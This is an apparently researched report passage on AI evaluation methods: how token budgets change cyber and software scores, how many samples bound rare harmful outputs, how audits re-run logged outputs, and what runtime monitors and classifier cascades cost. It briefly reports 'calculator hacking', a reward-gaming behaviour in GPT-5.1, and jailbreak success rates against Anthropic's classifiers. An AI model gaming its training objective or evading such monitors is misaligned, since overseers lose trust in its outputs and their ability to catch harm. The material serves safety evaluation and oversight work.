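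The small gains in software depend on which token budget counts as usual. TerminalBench limits time rather than tokens, with limits from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours and a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into a range of about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain starting from the top of that range. AISI found that performance on the two software tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. An evaluator therefore misses very little by stopping at 7.3 million tokens but a lot by stopping at 1 million.

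A tight limit can also distort comparisons between scaffolds. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of TerminalBench, found that most of the performance gap between a slower scaffold and a faster one disappeared when tasks had longer time limits.

About 8% of the narrow cyber tasks were solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. AISI found that the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

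AISI also converts these results into an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI had previously estimated that horizons at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them about every 2.9 months, although AISI's two estimates cover different periods.

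The token budget clearly affects the result, but the exact figures of 14 hours and 60% could change a good deal with longer tasks. The longest task in the cyber suite takes a human 12 hours, according to an earlier AISI post on the speed of cyber progress, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite unless AISI has since added longer ones. AISI also reported in that post that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as explaining that without this limit, success rates became too high to calculate a horizon.

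The Last Ones gives more direct evidence because it is one long task. The agent has to take 32 steps through a simulated company network to steal protected data, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's original study tested seven models released up to February 2026 on this range and a smaller industrial one. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens got them up to 59% further, and the best run reached step 22. Better models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges.

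### From human time to tokens

AISI compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The two quantities follow a power law, which means that multiplying one by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. AISI gives the exponent as roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work.

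AISI does not state which quantity the exponent applies to, and it describes the full analysis as forthcoming. There are two possibilities, with c as a constant and k as the exponent:

- tokens = c × time^k
- time = c × tokens^k, so that tokens grow in proportion to time^(1/k)

Suppose a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens and a week has 40 working hours. Under the first formula, even with k at its maximum of 1.0, a one-hour task would need 300,000 tokens and a one-week task 12 million, both far below AISI's figures. Under the second formula with k = 0.7, they would need 1.7 million and about 340 million tokens, which is much closer, though still short of AISI's billions. The exponent therefore most likely applies to tokens, with human time proportional to tokens^k, even though AISI's chart plots tokens against time. If so, a task that takes a human ten times longer needs between 10 and 27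 times as many tokens.

*Think Fast* (2026), a separate study, found a similar relationship. It estimated how difficult a question each model could handle without writing out its reasoning, measuring difficulty in both human time and reasoning tokens. Human time scaled as tokens to the power of 0.85, so questions that took people ten times as long took about 15 times as many tokens. Because the study used questions rather than agent tasks, it supports the general shape of the relationship more than the exact numbers.

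This may be partly because agents keep re-reading their own records. The 50-step run described earlier needs 23 times as many input tokens as a run of ten such steps. Once the software starts summarising the record, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A mixture of these two growth patterns would produce an exponent between 0.5 and 1.0.

The law is only a rough guide to any particular task. With the same starting point of 5,000 tokens, it predicts between 3.6 million and 60 million tokens for a 12-hour task, yet Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved AISI's longest tasks within 2.5 million. AISI warns that tasks vary widely around the trend and may need fewer tokens as models improve. It has tested the relationship only in cybersecurity and software.

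### Budgets of 100 million tokens and more

Some researchers have let models use well over 50 million tokens. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, a model rebuilds an existing program from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on this test. It made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agents 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a piece of software run faster, where a solution can always be improved. They compared the best solutions at different budgets using Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. They proved that making independent attempts and keeping the best raises the rating by 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The agents kept improving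 up to 100 million tokens. Several gained rating faster than that at first, but by the end all of them were gaining it more slowly.

At that stage, an evaluator gets better results by starting a new session than by continuing the old one. On one packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. By contrast, the best human contestants in programming competitions kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

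McFadyen and colleagues also split fixed budgets among several attempts. Ten shorter attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. On FrontierMath and the two software tests, ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget was close to the maximum, because each attempt needed millions of tokens to make progress. Many short attempts therefore can't replace one long attempt when the task is long.

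### When extra tokens do not help

Other studies found that more spending did not always lead to better results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on two kinds of security work. On Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, success rose with spending. On an investigation test, where agents search records for signs of an attack, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than some other models. Agents often made extra searches after they had missed the key evidence. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), average use per run ranged from 8.8 million tokens for one model to 58.1 million for another, and the models that used more tokens were not reliably better. Because this result compares different models, it doesn't show how any one of them would have performed with a different budget.

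Longer runs can make results worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance reached a plateau at a point that varied by model and subject, after which further steps often made agents unstable and lowered their performance. The effect also depends on how the extra tokens are used. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models solve programming problems under different token budgets. When a model wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the public examples, 31 results improved and none got worse. With twice that budget, a model wrote three programs and then judged them itself, and 18 results improved while 61 got worse. Much of the loss came from judging steps that returned no answer. Keeping the first available program in those cases turned the overall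 loss into a gain without using more tokens.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), helps to reconcile these findings with AISI's. It found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens for models from every period, but that this number grew over time. A budget that was more than enough for last year's models can therefore be too small for this year's.

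### What a large budget costs and who would pay for it

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks and the evaluator runs each five times, which makes 500 runs. At an average price of $1.20 per million tokens, and if every run uses its whole budget, the costs are:

| Budget per run | Total tokens | Cost per run | Cost of the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1.25 billion | $3 | $1,500 |
| 50 million | 25 billion | $60 | $30,000 |

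The assumed price matches AISI's experience, since its most expensive run under the 50-million limit cost just under $60. The average run cost only about $10, and at that rate the larger suite would cost $5,000. A newer model could cost far more. Yang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, so 25 billion would cost $100,000 without a discount for text the model has already processed.

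Some people object that such tests reveal little about ordinary use, because few customers would let an agent spend 50 million tokens on one task. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, points out that a Cybench score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model. It accepts high-budget results as upper bounds for judging risk, but not as a basis for comparing models. Evaluators can use one long run both to judge risk and to compare models, because it also contains the results for every smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets over a wide range. The more basic problem is that many evaluators don't publish their limits. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 gave no token budget.

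For dangerous abilities, the objection is weak at the budgets AISI used. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for a run of The Last Ones. An expert paid $60 an hour would cost $1,200 for the same 20 hours. The agent's budget is less than 7% of that, and an attacker with very modest funds could pay it. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* recommends comparing agent and human costs in this way, because a bigger task takes more work from a person or a machine. Prices also fall quickly, as described earlier, so many more people may soon be able to afford a budget that only a rich organisation can afford today.

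The objection is stronger when most attempts fail. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If only one run in 20 completed The Last Ones, each success would cost $1,600, more than the expert. The same measure can help an evaluator choose a budget. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker, but someone who badly wants one success may spend well beyond it.

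Evaluators also tend to give agents smaller budgets than they give the people in the comparison. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* gives the example of PaperBench, where human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The shorter limit may have been reasonable for the agents of early 2025, which stopped improving after a few hours, but it is harder to justify for models that can use the extra time.

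### How much is enough

AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which involves raising the budget until further increases no longer let the model solve harder tasks. A failure at that point is better evidence that the model lacks the ability. In a note, METR (2026) similarly says that the plain score is good enough when scores hardly change with spending, but that the measure has to take spending into account when scores rise steeply.

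McFadyen and colleagues use a simple formula to check whether a curve has levelled off:

growth = (score at the maximum budget − score at half the maximum) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

Growth is the estimated number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add to a model's score at the current rate. Anything below 1 point is classed as weak. For example, if a model scores 59% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million, growth is 3.3 points and the test has probably stopped too early. Growth was still above 1 point for all ten models on the narrow cyber tasks at 50 million tokens, and for all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million.

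In small tests, one or two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to cross the threshold. It takes two with 71 tasks and five runs each, and one with FrontierMath's 12 problems. A flat curve can also mean different things. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it got stuck early, whereas Mythos Preview levelled off near the end of the attack. An evaluator therefore has to look at the level of the curve as well as its slope. A better scaffold might still help a stuck model make progress.

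Predicting the high-budget score by extending the trend from short runs takes much less computation but can fail, even though success on the cyber tasks rises steadily with each doubling of the token budget. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, shows why. On an individual task, successful runs tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success climbs from low to high over a fairly narrow range of budgets. Success across a whole suite rises smoothly because this climb happens at different budgets for different tasks. A run that stops at 1 million tokens looks the same whether the task needs 20 million or the model can't do it at all.

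Short runs can still show whether a model is better than the last one. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, could tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens in total. But new models also solved new tasks, and it was hard to predict which ones from earlier results. An evaluator can therefore start with short runs and keep the large budgets for the hardest tasks, where a short run can't distinguish a model that needs more time from one that will never succeed.

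## How many outputs must be sampled to bound a rare failure

If an evaluator samples 1,000 of a model's answers and finds nothing dangerous, the result puts an easily calculated limit on how common dangerous answers can be, but it doesn't show that the model never gives them. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 times, about nine out of ten such tests will find nothing.

### The rule of three

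Suppose a model fails with the same probability p on every output, and the outputs are independent of each other. The chance that n outputs contain no failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If n independent samples contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 100 samples with no failures, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%. To rule out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence, the evaluator needs 2,995,731 samples with no failures, or about 3 million.

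Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate is above the bound, a test of this size has less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. For 99% confidence, the bound rises from 3 ÷ n to 4.6 ÷ n. An evaluator who checks the same outputs for 20 kinds of failure, and wants 95% confidence in all 20 bounds together, can allow each bound a twentieth of the 5% chance of error. Each bound is then about 6 ÷ n, so the sample must be twice as large to keep the bounds as low as 3 ÷ n was for the original sample.

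One failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, and two raise it to 6.3 ÷ n. This makes the test hard to pass even for a model that meets the standard. A model that fails once in 2 million outputs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of producing 3 million outputs without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, a model would have to fail no more than about once in 58 million outputs.

Measuring a failure rate takes far more samples than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that it takes 10 million samples to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes 300,000 samples with no failures.

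### What a clean sample costs

The table assumes 1,000 tokens at $10 per million for a short answer and 50 million tokens at $1 per million for an agent run.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples needed | Cost with short answers | Cost with agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $15 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30,000 | $150 million |
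| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $30 million | $150 billion |

Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes 3 billion tokens for the short answers and 1.5×10¹⁴ for the agent runs. The short answers would cost $30,000, which many organisations could pay, and a judge model at 0.2 cents per answer would add only $6,000. Almost nobody could pay for the agent runs, which would cost $30 million even at $10 per run, roughly the average that AISI reported under its 50-million-token limit.

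At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that produces a billion outputs a day would produce 1,000 failures a day. To show that a service of that size fails less than once a year on average, an evaluator would need about 1.1 trillion samples without a failure, or three years of the service's traffic. At a cent per sample, this would cost $11 billion.

Testing one answer per prompt misses many of these failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When 10,000 answers to each request were randomly sampled, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

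### Samples that are not independent

The 3 ÷ n bound applies to the average failure rate over some population of prompts, and it requires a fresh random prompt for each output. Many outputs from a few prompts are worth much less. A correction from survey statistics gives the approximate number of independent samples they are equivalent to:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of outputs per prompt and r is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. Angell and colleagues sampled 3.13 million outputs per model, 10,000 for each of 313 requests. Suppose all of them had been harmless. With a correlation of just 0.01, they would be worth about 31,000 independent samples, and the bound would be one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. If each prompt either always failed or never did, they would be worth 313 samples, and the bound would be about 1%.

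Failures cluster in practice. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. For one problem, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. A test set without 2/7 would have missed most of the failures, however many versions it included.

Rewording a prompt can also change the risk greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated that Phi-4 would comply with one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million attempts, but with one rewording of it 19% of the time. A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence about the others. To bound the average failure rate, an evaluator should spread the samples over as many different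 prompts as possible. Sampling one prompt repeatedly makes sense when the question is about that prompt.

### Failures that the judge misses

Three million answers are too many for people to check by hand, so a judge model has to detect the failures. If it detects a share s of them, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (s × n). With a judge that catches 80%, the evaluator needs 3.75 million samples with no detected failures instead of 3 million.

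This correction works only if the judge's misses are spread evenly over the different kinds of failure. If the judge always misses some type of harmful answer, a larger sample won't reveal it. Estimating s is also difficult because it requires a collection of known failures, which are hard to find. Failures written for the purpose may be easier to recognise than real ones.

False alarms don't weaken the bound if people check them, but the checking costs money. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers produces 3,000 false alarms in 3 million outputs. At five minutes each and $60 an hour, checking them takes 250 hours and costs $15,000, half as much as generating the answers.

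### Test prompts and real use

A bound from test prompts applies to real use only if people send similar prompts and the model responds to them the same way. OpenAI has tried to get closer to real use by replaying old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Judge models then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers finalised their predictions before looking at the real rates.

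When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with a test made of prompts that had caused problems before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the test 54%. It predicted the rates themselves less accurately. Overall, its predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

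The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training objective that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If a bound of one in a million were wrong by the same factor, a billion outputs a day could include 21,000 failures. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment, including the model's tools, differed from the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The problem therefore looks fixable for chat, but agents that depend on the changing state of outside systems are harder to simulate.

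The study also aimed to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high takes 100,000 samples without a single case. Even at that rate, a billion outputs a day would include about 30,000 cases. Replaying conversations makes the sample more realistic but doesn't reduce the number of samples required.

Outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats, and found the predictions weaker but still informative. Neither source covers a determined attacker, who searches for prompts that work instead of drawing them at random.

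### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Several methods try to use fewer samples. A prompt can be risky even if its first answer is harmless, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate an elicitation probability for each prompt, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They also look at how quickly the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

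Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to much larger numbers of prompts. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the riskiest prompt by the same factor.

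Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts fails once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts would fail about once in 460 attempts and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. An evaluator sampling one answer from each of the 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failures.

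The main experiments involved requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are worse than overestimates in a safety test, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

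Estimating the elicitation probabilities also takes computation, which reduces the saving. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a statement of how to make chlorine gas. That takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other way of giving the same information. When they sampled answers, they drew at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. They tested forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would rely on the untested assumption that the method works for a millionfold increase.

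According to a later mathematical analysis in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the method's forecasts are normally somewhat too high, but they can be too low if the test prompts miss a rare type of prompt that often causes failures. An evaluator can't tell from the test results alone whether such a type is missing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) lists the analysis's assumptions, including that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

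### Making failures common on purpose

In importance sampling, the evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. If P is the probability that the original model would write a given output, and Q is the probability that the altered model would, then

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ N) × the sum of P ÷ Q over all failures,

where N is the number of outputs sampled from the altered model. For example, suppose the altered model produces 50 failures in 500 outputs, and each of them was 1,000 times likelier than under the original model. Each one counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. If the evaluator had taken the 500 samples from the original model, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no failure.

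Angell and colleagues make the altered model by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations (the values it computes while processing text) so that it refuses less often. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on small models that answer in a single turn without reasoning first.

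Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further and retrain the model's weights to produce the altered version. The training rewards outputs that move towards the failure and penalises drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For the simplest kind of event, the appearance of certain tokens, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than direct sampling at rates below one in 10 million, even counting the computation for training.

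But these results come from GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion). In the GPT-2 tests with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for the rarest events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to check a precise limit.

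The main danger is that the altered model fails in different ways from the original. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a related method, gives the example of an altered model that insults people by calling them "numbskull", when the original is more likely to say "buffoon". The altered model produces plenty of insults but hardly any that the original would use, so the estimate comes out too low. The sample can't reveal this error, because the missing failures are not in it.

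A low estimate from importance sampling is therefore weaker evidence than a large clean sample. The clean sample's 3 ÷ n bound covers every form of failure that the judge can recognise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm from the outputs they observe that the altered model covers the forms they haven't seen.

Long outputs also make the correction unstable, because P ÷ Q is a product with one factor for every token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% on each token, always in the same direction, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. Agent runs can be far longer, and none of these studies shows that the method works on them.

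In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They pause at intervals and shift computation to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure. They identify these answers from the model's activations, so this method also requires access to the model's internals.

### Searching the prompts instead

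Other researchers sample certain prompts more often instead of altering the model. In Kim and colleagues' method, the evaluator starts with random versions of a maths problem, notes which names and numbers occur in the failures, and samples those more often in the next round. The final estimate corrects for this uneven sampling, as in importance sampling. The method needed 156 times fewer model calls than random sampling in the best case, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, and 4 to 16 times fewer in other cases. It works best when failures are concentrated on a few inputs, and the evaluator has to find some failures before knowing which inputs to sample more often. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to estimate.

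*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs access only to a model's answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, and 10% of those produce a very long one, then 1% of all prompts produce a very long one. After six such steps, the evaluator reaches a one-in-a-million event, but each step only requires finding a one-in-ten event. At each step, the program makes small changes to the prompts that have produced the most extreme answers so far and keeps the new versions whose answers meet that step's threshold.

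Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. But length is an unusually convenient measure, because a program can measure how close a harmless answer is to the limit. There is no obvious equivalent for a binary outcome, such as whether an agent deletes a database. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

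### Estimating a failure without seeing one

Importance sampling still depends on finding examples of the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't, because the space of possible inputs is too large to search thoroughly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried both approaches on the simple task of estimating how often a model's most likely next token is a particular rare one.

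Their alternative uses the activations just before the model chooses a token. The evaluator collects these from ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts, one of which points towards the rare token. Any first part can be combined with any second part, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. The evaluator then counts how many combinations would make the model choose the rare token, which can happen even if none of the original inputs produces it.

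The calculation assumes that the two parts vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same task at rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and explains that the method guarantees only that the parts are uncorrelated. In real activations they can still depend on each other, which biases the estimate. The task also involves only a single token, while the meaning of a harmful answer can depend on hundreds. This work is promising for failures that nobody can find by searching, but evaluators can't yet use it to certify a large model.

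### How many answers before the first unsafe one

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many answers a model will give to a prompt until one is unsafe. If the answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the average is 1 ÷ p answers. They aim for a lower bound on this number that holds for 90% of new prompts. For a prompt with a known failure rate of one in a million, that bound would be about 105,000 answers, because the first failure has a 10% chance of coming earlier.

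Most prompts produce no unsafe answer before the sampling budget runs out. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while most patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt the statistics developed for such trials. They first train a small model to predict, from the text of a prompt, how many answers must be sampled before an unsafe one appears. They then sample answers to a separate set of prompts and adjust the predictions until the bounds hold about 90% of the time. Because they decide in advance how many answers to sample for each prompt, they can allocate the budget to make the adjustment as reliable as possible.

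The experiment used 99,442 sentence openings from a dataset about toxic language and a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. The bounds held close to 90% of the time at every budget tested. The experiment took about 30 million answers, ten times as many as the rule of three requires for a one-in-a-million bound. Training the small prediction model used roughly 25 million of them, with 500 answers for each of about 50,000 prompts. After training, computing a bound for a new prompt takes one call to that model. These bounds could help a developer decide which prompts need stricter checks.

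The guarantee holds only on average over all prompts, so an evaluator can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds are correct. The researchers treated an automatic toxicity classifier's verdicts as the truth and assumed that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. They also capped the bounds below 2,400 answers. If answers are independent, a 90% bound of 2,400 corresponds to a failure rate of about one in 23,000, which is still much higher than one in a million.

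### Re-running logged outputs

The same arithmetic helps an auditor who wants to check that the declared model really produced a set of logged outputs. The auditor re-runs a random share f of the log and compares the results. If the developer altered k of the outputs, or produced them with a different model, the chance that none of the k ends up in the sample is

(1 − f)^k.

If an auditor re-runs a random fraction f of the log, about 3 ÷ f outputs must have been altered for the auditor to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. An auditor who re-runs 1% of the log will therefore probably catch at least one of 299 altered outputs, but will miss all of them 90% of the time if there are only 10. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of a million outputs, the auditor would almost certainly catch at least one of the 10,000 altered outputs.

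Random re-runs can therefore detect a widespread substitution with little computation, but they are likely to miss a few edited answers. If all 3,200 sequences in the re-run described earlier matched, the auditor could rule out an altered share above about 0.09%, whether the log contained a million outputs or a billion.

Repeating 1% of the generation takes about 1% of the original computation if the auditor's chips run as efficiently as the developer's. An exact comparison also needs the matching set-up that Cankaya describes. A looser check can be faster because the auditor already has the complete text, so the model can process all the tokens in parallel and calculate how likely it was to write each one. But this check has to tolerate small numerical differences, so a slightly modified model might pass. If the check detects only a share d of altered outputs, the chance that the audit finds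 none rises to (1 − f × d)^k, so a check that misses half of them needs a sample about twice as large.

The developer must not know in advance which outputs the auditor will choose. One solution is for the developer to hand over a digital fingerprint of the complete log before the auditor draws the sample, so that the auditor can detect any later change. The auditor would still need a separate count of the service's traffic to notice outputs that the developer never logged.

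## Checking every output while a model is in use

An auditor who re-runs a sample of logged outputs learns about answers that users have already read. To stop a harmful answer, a developer has to check every answer as the model writes it, because nobody knows in advance which answers will be harmful. The number of checks therefore grows with traffic, unlike the number of clean samples needed under the 3 ÷ n rule.

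### A second model that reads everything

The simplest monitor is a second model, usually smaller than the main model, that reads every exchange (a user's message and the reply) and classifies it as harmless or harmful. If both models process the same tokens, then by the two-operations rule, the fraction of computation added is the monitor's active parameters divided by the main model's. In the 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate the overhead of filtering for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku at about 25% of inference.

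Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day, each 1,000 tokens long, with a model of 100 billion active parameters. A monitor with 25 billion active parameters needs 5×10²² operations a day to read them all. At 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that takes about 5,800 chips running day and night, which cost roughly $280,000 a day at $2 an hour each. If traffic doubles, the monitor still adds 25% to the model's computation, but it needs about 11,600 chips.

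### A cheap check on everything, a stronger one on the rest

Nearly all traffic is harmless, and a much weaker classifier can recognise most of it as such. In a two-stage design, often called a cascade, a cheap check screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. With each cost expressed as a share of the guarded model's own inference,

added cost = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost.

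If the lighter check adds 0.5% to computation and escalates 5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier that adds 25% for each one, monitoring adds 0.5% + 5% × 25% = 1.75% in total. The service above would then need about 400 chips for monitoring instead of 5,800, and those 400 would cost $19,000 a day.

Most of the 1.75% still comes from the stronger classifier, so the escalation rate matters more here than the computation used by the first check. At an escalation rate of 20%, the total rises to 5.5%. An operator can tolerate some increase, because a false alarm in the first stage uses only a little extra computation, and the user never notices it unless the stronger classifier also flags the exchange. The delay from running the stronger classifier also affects only the escalated exchanges.

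A miss in the first stage is more serious, since the stronger classifier never receives the exchange. The share of harmful exchanges that the whole system catches is

share caught = share escalated × share of those that the stronger classifier recognises.

Two stages that each catch 95% catch about 90% together. Operators therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade performed slightly better than the strong classifier alone in some of their tests. They think the two classifiers make different mistakes, so the first check removes a larger share of the strong classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections.

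### Anthropic's classifiers and the "40 times cheaper" claim

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published how much computation two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers use. The classifiers block answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed.

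According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version of the classifiers increased the computation needed for inference by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% but raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The January 2026 version adds about 1% to the computation and refuses 0.05% of requests.

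The 1% figure applies only to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. A separate classifier uses the same amount of computation whichever model it checks, so the same system would add about 2% to the computation of a model that needs half as much per token.

The paper behind the new version, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, claims a 40-fold reduction in computation. A reader might assume that the comparison is with the 2025 version, but it is with an intermediate design that Anthropic built later and that cost half as much again. The paper compares four systems:

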